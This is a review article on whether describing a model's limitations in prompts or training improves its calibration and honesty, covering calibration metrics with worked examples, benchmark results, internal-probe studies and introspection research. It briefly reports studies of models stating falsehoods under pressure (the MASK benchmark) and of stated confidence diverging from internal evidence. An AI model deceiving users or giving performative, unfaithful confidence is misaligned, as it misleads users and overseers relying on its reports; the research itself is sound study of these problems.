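# Does telling AI models about their own limitations improve their calibration and honesty?

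## What it means to tell a model its limits, and how to test whether it helped

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Developers who build on such a model usually steer it with a system prompt, which is standing text placed before the conversation. Alongside rules on tone and format, many include true statements about the model's weaknesses, such as that its training data ends at a certain date or that it sometimes makes things up. A statement about what a model can and cannot do is called a self-description, whether developers supply it in the prompt or through training. Developers hope that self-descriptions will make the model's confidence match its accuracy, but they may only make the model sound more careful, and the two outcomes are hard to tell apart.

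Suppose a system prompt warns a model that it may invent details about obscure topics. A user then asks on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first aired. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this question to illustrate the rare facts that current models still get wrong. The model names a station and adds that it could be mistaken. If it would also add this caveat when naming the capital of France, the caveat carries no information about the television station and is a performative disclaimer, one that appears whether or not the particular answer is doubtful. Testing whether the warning helped requires asking the model many questions, with and without the warning, and comparing which answers get caveats.

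The line about obscure topics is a general warning, but other self-descriptions are more specific. A developer can give the model a dated fact, such as its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data, or its reliable knowledge, ends). She can tell it how much of a resource remains, usually space in its context window. The context window is the amount of text, counted in word fragments called tokens, that the model can take into account at once. She can also show the model a track record of past successes and failures. Instead of putting the description in the prompt, she can train the model on examples until it learns the description.

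These differ in how much a model could do with them, even in principle. A cutoff date separates questions about events before it from questions about events after it, while "You can be wrong" applies equally to every question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two kinds of description that models produce of themselves. Some state a property over many cases, such as about 70% accuracy on mathematics questions. Others compare cases, such as being more confident on one input than on another. A developer can write the first kind for a model in advance, but not the second, because she has not seen the questions.

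### Evidence, instruction or role

A model can respond to a self-description in at least three ways, and all of them can end in the same cautious sentence.

A model can treat a description of its limits as evidence. If it would have said 90%, but reads that it gets about 60% of such questions right, it has a reason to lower its confidence. But if the description is the same for every question, the model needs other information to tell *which* answers deserve less confidence. That information could come from the question, where an unfamiliar name is a clue, or from privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.

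A model can treat a description of its limits as an instruction to sound cautious. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, tested a prompt that simply told the model to be very cautious and to give most of its answers low confidence. This improved calibration on an object-counting task with GPT-3.5, an old model by now. Under the plain prompt, answers with 100% confidence were right about half the time. Under the cautious prompt, they were right about 90% of the time, and answers with 10% confidence were right about 10% of the time. The word "most" may matter, since it let the model choose which answers kept a high score, and on this task it chose well. But stated confidence can also change when the accuracy of the answers doesn't. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that added a fixed direction to a model's internal activations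 only while the model was stating its confidence, not while it was solving the problem. The stated confidence rose and fell almost in proportion to the strength of the added direction.

A model can also treat the description as a role. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, written as if by a person with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they are incapable. They then gave the models multiple-choice factual questions that were not in the training set, with "I don't know" as an extra option. On questions that both versions answered correctly without that option, the "incapable" models put 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability on "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief. The two versions' knowledge differed by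 no more than about two percentage points.

That result is a little alarming for developers who write honest warnings into prompts, because the effect did not depend on training. When Wu and colleagues put the belief in the prompt instead, the behavioural changes reappeared in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Both failures were competence tasks on Qwen3-8B. The experiment compared two extremes, incapable and capable, so it probably overstates the effect of one modest sentence. Still, a model told "you are often wrong" can play that role and withhold answers it could have given.

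*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) offers a useful way to separate how confident a model sounds from how confident it is. The paper varies the instructions in the system prompt, then shows the finished answer to the same model in a fresh context without the instruction and asks again how likely the answer is to be correct. This design works less well for testing self-descriptions. Removing an instruction to sound persuasive leaves the evidence intact, but removing a warning that gives the model's true track record also removes evidence, so doubt that vanishes in the fresh context may still have been real. If the model still doubts the answer there, its doubt did not depend on the warning.

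### Measuring confidence

A model's stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the probability or wording it uses to express how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish it from two other signals. One is the internal probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, which users never see. The other is behaviour, chiefly hedging (weakening a claim with words such as "possibly") and abstention (declining to answer, or saying "I don't know"). These signals can conflict, so a result about one does not automatically hold for the others.

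Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 70%, about 70% are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the $N$ answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

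Zero is perfect. The value shifts somewhat with the choice of groups, a known nuisance.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. This is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

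Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding ten points to every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged.

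### A worked example

A model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives 90% confidence every time. All its answers fall into one confidence group, with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so its ECE is 0.30. For the Brier score, each right answer has a squared error of $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ and each wrong one has $0.9^2 = 0.81$, which averages to $0.6 \times 0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.81 = 0.33$. Every pair of answers is tied on confidence, so AUROC is 0.5.

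Now the developer tells the model that it is overconfident, and the model starts reporting 60% confidence in every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, so ECE drops to 0. The Brier score improves to $0.6 \times 0.16 + 0.4 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. AUROC is still 0.5 because every answer gets the same confidence, which doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

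Compare a model that can tell its answers apart. It says 80% on 60 questions and gets 48 of them right, and it says 30% on the other 40 and gets 12 right. The total is still 60. Both groups match their stated confidence, so ECE is again 0. The Brier score adds up the 48 right and 12 wrong answers at 80%, then the 12 right and 28 wrong answers at 30%:

$$\frac{48(0.04)+12(0.64)+12(0.49)+28(0.09)}{100} = 0.18$$

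To compute AUROC, we pair each right answer with each wrong one, which gives $60 \times 40 = 2400$ pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $48 \times 28 = 1344$ of them, and another 912 are ties, which count as half each. The AUROC is therefore $(1344 + 912/2)/2400 = 1800/2400 = 0.75$.

| Confidence on 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
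| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on 60, 30% on 40 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

ECE cannot distinguish the last two rows, although the difference between them is most of what a user would care about. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) already points out that a constant score equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but barely informative. The Brier score does differ between the two rows, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the decomposition that explains how. Part of the score is uncertainty in the data, $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, which a model with this accuracy cannot remove by adjusting its average confidence. Miscalibration adds $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for the model that always says 90%, and informative variation subtracts 0.06 for the model that says 80% or 30%.

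The two improved rows show two kinds of change, which *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls uniform and differential shifts. Going from 90% to 60% on every answer is a uniform shift, because confidence falls by 30 points on right and wrong answers alike. Going from 90% on every answer to the 80/30 pattern is a differential shift. It lowers average confidence by 20 points on the right answers and 45 on the wrong ones, which adds information about which answers are wrong.

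Kaddour and colleagues saw both in real models. They had coding agents (models that work through a task with software tools) estimate whether finished patches to software projects were correct, on 100 tasks, and compared an ordinary review prompt with one that told the agent to hunt for bugs first. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30, but the agent got no better at telling working patches from failing ones. Its confidence fell by 0.11 on patches that worked and 0.12 on patches that failed, and AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. Routine statistical rescaling of the original estimates cut ECE to 0.01 without a new prompt. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 looked better: confidence fell by 0.18 on failures against 0.05 on successes for Gemini, and by 0.16 against 0.08 for Claude, though neither difference is statistically significant alone. The bug-hunting prompt also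 made agents work longer, about 23 steps against 13, so any gain for Gemini and Claude may have come from examining the code more closely, which a self-description does not tell a model to do.

Training can produce the same illusion. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalizes the squared gap between confidence and outcome. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. Training had shifted the model's stated confidence among a few frequently used high values until the average matched its accuracy.

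A uniform shift still has some value. If a model is right 60% of the time, somebody deciding whether to use it at all would rather hear 60% than 90%. But a developer who knows that the model's stated confidence is 30 points too high can subtract the 30 points herself.

An AUROC of 0.75 is less useful than it sounds. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became small only at about 0.95 and above.

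### Two senses of honesty

Writers on this subject use "honest" to mean either that a model's words match its own internal evidence or that they match the facts. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) includes both in a single definition. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate them in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement and compare its statement with that belief, so a model that is sincerely mistaken passes. Across 27 models, those with more training compute held more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60).

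The same distinction applies to confidence, but by degree. Yona and colleagues measure a model's internal uncertainty by whether it would give a conflicting answer if asked again, and they count a hedge as faithful when it reflects that uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) scores hedges claim by claim. The sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" is firm about the profession and tentative about the year. The score is one minus the average gap between how firmly each claim is worded and the model's internal confidence in it. If the wording counted as 1.0 for the profession and 0.5 for the year, and the internal confidence were 1.0 and 0.9, the gaps would be 0 and 0.4, and the score would be 0.8.

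Suppose the model in the television station example would name the same wrong station ten times out of ten. Saying "I am sure" would then be an honest mistake, faithful to its internal evidence but false. If a warning gets it to say "about 60%" on this and every other question, its stated confidence fits its record better but its internal evidence worse. A self-description can therefore improve honesty in one sense while damaging it in the other, and an experiment that reports only calibration will miss the damage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also acknowledges that honesty in the internal sense has no operational definition where researchers cannot find out what a model assesses to be true.

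### Four checks on a self-description

If the warning helped, discrimination should rise. AUROC, or the separate changes in confidence on right and wrong answers, tests directly for this differential shift. The starting point may be very low. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of how six frontier models guess an author's age, found that for five of them stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers, while differences in average confidence between models were large and stable. A warning that only lowers such a model's average confidence makes it resemble a less confident model, but no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The test also needs many questions. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval around GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC of 0.58 in the study by Kaddour and colleagues ran from 0.46 to 0.70, wide enough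 to hide most plausible effects.

A true description should help more than a false one. If a model's own record by subject helps no more than the same record with the subjects swapped, the model responded to the record's tone, not its content. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, used a similar control in training. He sampled a small model, Gemma 3 4B, ten times on each of 2,000 trivia questions, turned the number of correct samples into a confidence target, and trained the model on those targets. AUROC on new questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774. When the targets were shuffled among the questions, it was 0.501, so learning to produce varied numbers was not enough. The result is exploratory, as the version Cacioli had registered in advance failed because a filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. The successful model also gave only two confidence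 levels, 5% and 95%, and was right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. By the arithmetic above, its ECE was roughly 0.18. It discriminated well but was poorly calibrated, so AUROC and ECE should be reported together.

A model's decisions should be consistent with the confidence it states. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention scores zero. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4\lambda$ from answering, so it should abstain once $\lambda$ passes 1.5. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that when the penalty for wrong answers was raised on three benchmarks, the models' stated confidence and its calibration held steady, but the models didn't use that confidence to decide when to abstain. If describing such a model's limits to it improves its stated confidence, the improvement is in a number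 the model doesn't use when deciding whether to answer.

Accuracy should not fall. In Cacioli's successful run it dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. Abstention can hide such a loss. If the 80/30 model from the worked example declines every question it rates at 30%, its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 60% to 80% and it looks more reliable, but it gives 48 correct answers instead of 60. Yona and colleagues ask evaluators to report accuracy over all questions alongside accuracy over attempted ones. They also ask them to check for losses on unrelated tasks, since a model that learns to decline obscure questions often becomes evasive on easy ones too.

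## How well a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

Without a description of their own limitations, recent models usually express more confidence in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their stated confidence tends to be too high, especially on hard questions. These results also depend a lot on how researchers ask models for their confidence.

### Asking a model how sure it is

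Four early papers established this field. Kadavath and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) showed a model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and used the probability the model gave to the word "true" as its confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022) trained a model to write its confidence as text. Tian and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) found that for models tuned on human feedback, a written number was often better calibrated than the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. Written numbers are also easier to get, because companies often hide token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2024) then compared many prompts and found that the written numbers were too high, possibly because models imitate how people express confidence.

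A prompt can ask a model to state its confidence as a number before or after it answers. Asking beforehand gives a forecast of whether the model can handle the question, which helps a developer decide whether to send the question to a stronger model. Someone reading a particular answer needs the number given afterwards, because it concerns that answer. Researchers also ask for confidence in words, such as on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that they convert to numbers, or let the model choose between answering and passing.

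Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether different ways of eliciting confidence measure the same thing. They had five small Qwen2.5 models give a number from 0 to 100, choose one of five labels, and decide whether to answer or pass. They decided in advance that the formats should have a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but the actual correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The numbers varied little, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions with such high numbers, even though a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so passing made sense only below 67% confidence.

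Larger models' stated confidence is more consistent. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. Confidence stated along with the answer separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.94 for Claude and 0.96 for DeepSeek. These values are rough because the two models made only 17 errors between them. When the researchers kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence, the scores moved by only 4 to 8 points on average, but this still moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Asking DeepSeek afterwards whether its answer was true made it underconfident, with an average confidence of 78% although 91% of its answers were right. Mistakes in the answer key also caused several right answers given with high confidence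 to count as overconfident errors, until the researchers corrected the key by hand.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that six open models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. They took exam questions with four options and showed the models each option both ways. On average, confidence in the models' "own" answers was 16 points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points higher when written as a percentage and 27 points higher when expressed in words.

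Moving the answer to the user's side also lowered ECE, by 0.10 to 0.26 on average depending on the method. But three of every four options were wrong, so any general drop in confidence would have lowered ECE, whether or not the models got better at spotting the wrong options. Still, the experiment shows that part of the overconfidence comes from the format of the conversation, which a developer can change without telling the model anything about itself. Training had a larger effect. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities, training the models to follow instructions had raised average ECE by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added about 3 more.

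### Measurements on recent models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models' stated confidence tracks their accuracy, using 200 multiple-choice questions kept private so that models could not have trained on them. A quarter are spatial puzzles, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a specific word from a well-known book, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*. The rest ask for practically unknowable facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The prompt asks for an answer and a probability, and explains that 25 means guessing among the four options. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each took the test three times.

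The benchmark compares every model with a guesser that picks at random and always states 25% confidence. The guesser's expected Brier score is $0.25 \times 0.75^2 + 0.75 \times 0.25^2 = 0.1875$, and five of the fifteen models did worse. The comparison is a little unfair because even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than the guesser. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% confidence scores 0.22, because outcomes with a probability near 50% are harder to predict than those with a probability near 25%. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy, which is $a(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$. The last column of the table gives that score, calculated from the published accuracies.

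| ConfidenceBench | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
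| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash state somewhat useful confidence, even though both score worse than the guesser. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about as well by giving 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored far better with a constant confidence, since it mostly gave values either near 25% or above 80%. The single human volunteer, who had one minute per question and internet access, matched the best models' Brier score despite lower accuracy.

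The test probably makes every model look better calibrated than it is. Its categories differ so much in difficulty that a model does much better just by recognizing an unknowable question, which is easier than noticing a mistake in its own calculation. The best models were too cautious on the unknowable questions, where they stated about 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that.

Ordinary exam questions offer fewer such clues. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 8,000 text questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and eight models on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Each model gave an answer, a justification of at most 30 words and a probability. Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated on the text questions, but on the image questions its average confidence was 10.1 points above its accuracy, with an ECE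 of 0.108. Because these two figures are nearly equal, the model must have been overconfident at almost every level of confidence. All eight models were overconfident on the image questions, and the largest gap was 59.6 points. Limiting justifications to 30 words may have lowered some models' accuracy.

Answers with higher confidence were still generally right more often. Choi and colleagues therefore used confidence only to sort answers into groups, then checked samples from those groups. This gave good estimates of overall accuracy even where the stated confidence levels were wrong.

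How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. One set, LifeEval, let them vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and asks for the age at death and the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the real probability. On average, the models stated 34% for a one-year margin, when the real figure was about 10%, and 81% for a 20-year margin, when it was 92%.

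So a warning that a model is overconfident would have been true for the hard version of this task and false for the easy one. Models built to reason before answering adjusted their confidence better to the difficulty. Their stated confidence correlated at 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary chat models.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly posed. The model's forecasts for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time.

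The forecasts still helped distinguish the problems the model was more likely to settle. It settled four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.714, but this estimate is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Part of the overconfidence may also come from how the problems were chosen, because the highest of many noisy estimates tend to be too high. Telling the model that it settles about a tenth of such problems would by itself correct only the average forecast.

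Calibration figures for the newest models are scarce, partly because developers rarely publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some.

### Signals inside the network

Some models' stated confidence hardly varies. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open reasoning models. Many of the answers were wrong, but fewer than 5% had confidence below one half. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports even less variation in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images, when it was tested on degraded pictures. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%, even in low light, where only 22% of its answers were right. But an internal confidence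 score taken from the same predictions separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* examines this mismatch in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers had each model try every problem 50 times to find its real success rate. Just before the model began to answer, they also recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer. Then they trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the success rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the real rates. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

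The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 would mean they were perpendicular. The paper concludes that the models have the information they need for accurate confidence but fail to put it into words.

Perpendicular directions are limited evidence that the signals are separate, because two weighted sums with perpendicular weights can still rise and fall together if the underlying numbers are correlated. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each signal, which were about as far apart as random sets. They also calculated the directions by subtracting average hidden states in low cases from those in high cases, and got a less clear result. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its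 confidence, and fell to −0.63 when it had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. The researchers attribute this to reasoning disrupting the confidence signal, but the combined prompt asked for the rating before any written reasoning, so their explanation is hard to accept as it stands.

The researchers then used the first probe's predictions to correct the model's stated confidence. For each question, they added just enough of the confidence direction to the hidden states to make the model state the number the probe predicted. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut ECE from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral-7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are large improvements, but the information came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the model's graded answers. The method made the model repeat the probe's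 estimate rather than use the signal itself.

It is also unclear how much of such a signal reflects the model rather than the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a simple classifier given only the words of the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the probe did no better than the classifier at the layer where the probe's signal first appeared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for correctness. After accounting for the difficulty of the question, hidden states early in the reasoning add little to predictions of correctness across different questions. They still separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which no property of the question could explain.

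Other experiments suggest that stated confidence is more closely tied to the network's internal states than the perpendicular directions imply. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the larger Gemma 3 27B. They took the hidden state at the line break right after the model's answer, before the model states its confidence, and moved it from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer had not changed. Swapping states between two high-confidence questions had no such effect. The network therefore seems to evaluate the answer while processing it and to use that evaluation later when it states its confidence.

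That judgement can be mistaken. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured a signal at the same line break and found that it correlated at 0.60 with stated confidence but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. Among wrong answers alone, the correlation with stated confidence was still 0.60. This partly reconciles the two sets of findings. A model's stated confidence can accurately reflect an internal judgement that is only loosely related to whether the answer is right, while a probe trained on graded answers picks up information that the judgement leaves out.

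How much information is missing from stated confidence probably varies by model. On 842 questions to the small Qwen models, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070). But it carried only half as much information about which answers were right, because it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. For Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among repeated answers did. Agreement had an AUROC of only 0.77 to 0.79, partly because the models often repeated the same mistake.

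### Whether a prompt could bring the signal out

If a model has usable information that its stated confidence leaves out, a description of its limitations might help by prompting it to examine its answer, or might only change the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* gives some reason to expect the second outcome. The researchers asked each question under eleven versions of the prompt, most of which told the model how confident to be. They then found a confidence direction by comparing the hidden states behind high and low confidence ratings of the same question. Because each comparison stayed within one question, the direction captured what changed with the rating, not which questions were hard. A warning that worked by moving the hidden states along this direction would shift stated confidence uniformly across questions.

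The same paper also tested SteerConf, Zhou and colleagues' method of combining answers from cautious and confident prompts. SteerConf reduced ECE from 35.1 to 24.3 points for Mistral and from 36.0 to 19.5 for Qwen, but raised it from 14.9 to 46.3 for Llama. The Brier score got worse for all three. Qwen's average error on individual questions also grew, from 36.9 to 41.4 points, even though its ECE fell. Mistral's average error fell from 40.0 to 29.1 points, but its Brier score still got worse because that score gives large errors more weight. This suggests that the prompts left Mistral with some larger errors.

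## What models know about themselves before they are told

When developers tell a model about its limits, they may be adding information, correcting a false belief or repeating what the model already knows, depending on how much it knew about itself beforehand.

### The test for privileged access

A model can often predict its own behaviour without privileged access to it. If it predicts that it will fail a question about a minor medieval battle, it may be inferring this from language models' tendency to get obscure facts wrong, and any other model could make the same inference. Evidence of privileged access therefore requires model A to predict its own behaviour better than an equally able model B can predict A's from the same outside evidence.

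*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared how well two models predicted the behaviour of one of them. The first model was trained to predict properties of its own responses in hypothetical situations, and the second was trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself more accurately than the second did. When Binder and colleagues then changed how the first model behaved, its predictions changed to match, which it could not have learned from records of its old behaviour.

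One possible mechanism is self-simulation, in which the model partly computes the response it would give and reads the property off that. One of the paper's authors suggests this in the online discussion *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, and adds that it's easy to find tasks where models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Self-simulation would also do little to help a model recognize its limits. A model might correctly predict which television station it would name for *To Serve and Protect* without knowing that the station is wrong.

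Another possible explanation is that models with similar training tend to behave alike, and each model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested this by asking models whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, then comparing the replies with the probabilities that various models assigned to those sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than its similarity to the other models would predict.

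*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) raises a related problem with models' reports of their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are. A model that reports a high temperature after writing a wild sentence may not have any special knowledge of its settings, because anyone who read the sentence could guess the same. The researchers therefore compared these self-reports with guesses from other models that saw the same prompt and sentence.

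### Predicting right and wrong answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2026) applied the comparison directly to models' knowledge of their limits. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models of similar size, to predict which questions from the exam benchmark MMLU each of them would get right. The predictor received only the question in one version, and both the question and the answer in the other.

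| Whose answers | Who predicts | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Averaged over the two targets, the model itself did about 0.01 better than the other model when it was given only the question, and about 0.02 worse when it was also given the answer. Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

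The paper emphasizes accuracy more than AUROC. Llama was 77.6% accurate at predicting its own results from the question alone, and Qwen was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's. But Llama answered 78.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate. The AUROC figures are better evidence and support the same conclusion.

Training could have hidden some private knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them. Overall ability mattered far more than whose answers a model was predicting. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for all five models, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.84, and it scored lowest on its own answers. Gemma3-4B reached only 0.59 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B reached 0.82 on Gemma3-4B's answers.

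Training on a history of graded answers did help. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, including itself. It then predicted its own correctness better than a copy trained only on its own graded answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. It was also trained on about eight times as many answers, which may explain part of the gain. It also predicted the correctness of Phi-3-mini, whose answers were not in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876, against 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers. In a version given only the question, the chosen option and the name of the model that had answered, leaving out the name lowered AUROC only slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847.

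A predictor trained on such a record therefore learns mostly about questions and answers in general, and little about any one model. When Xiao and colleagues moved the predictor from MMLU to trivia questions, it still separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.896), but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.105. Rescaling its confidence with 5% of the trivia data brought ECE down to 0.031.

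Records of past answers can also help when they are included in the prompt. For each new question, Xiao and colleagues retrieved the five most similar past questions and showed them to Qwen3-32B, along with the answers and whether they were right. Its AUROC for judging Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.725 to 0.796, and ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.119. Because each question came with its own evidence, confidence shifted differently across questions, which a single statement about average accuracy does not achieve. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the examples.

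Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can hide private knowledge. Models tend to get the same questions right, about 80% of the time on factual questions and 75% on mathematics, so an internal signal that predicts Gemma's success would also predict Llama's on most questions. The researchers therefore trained probes on the hidden states of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

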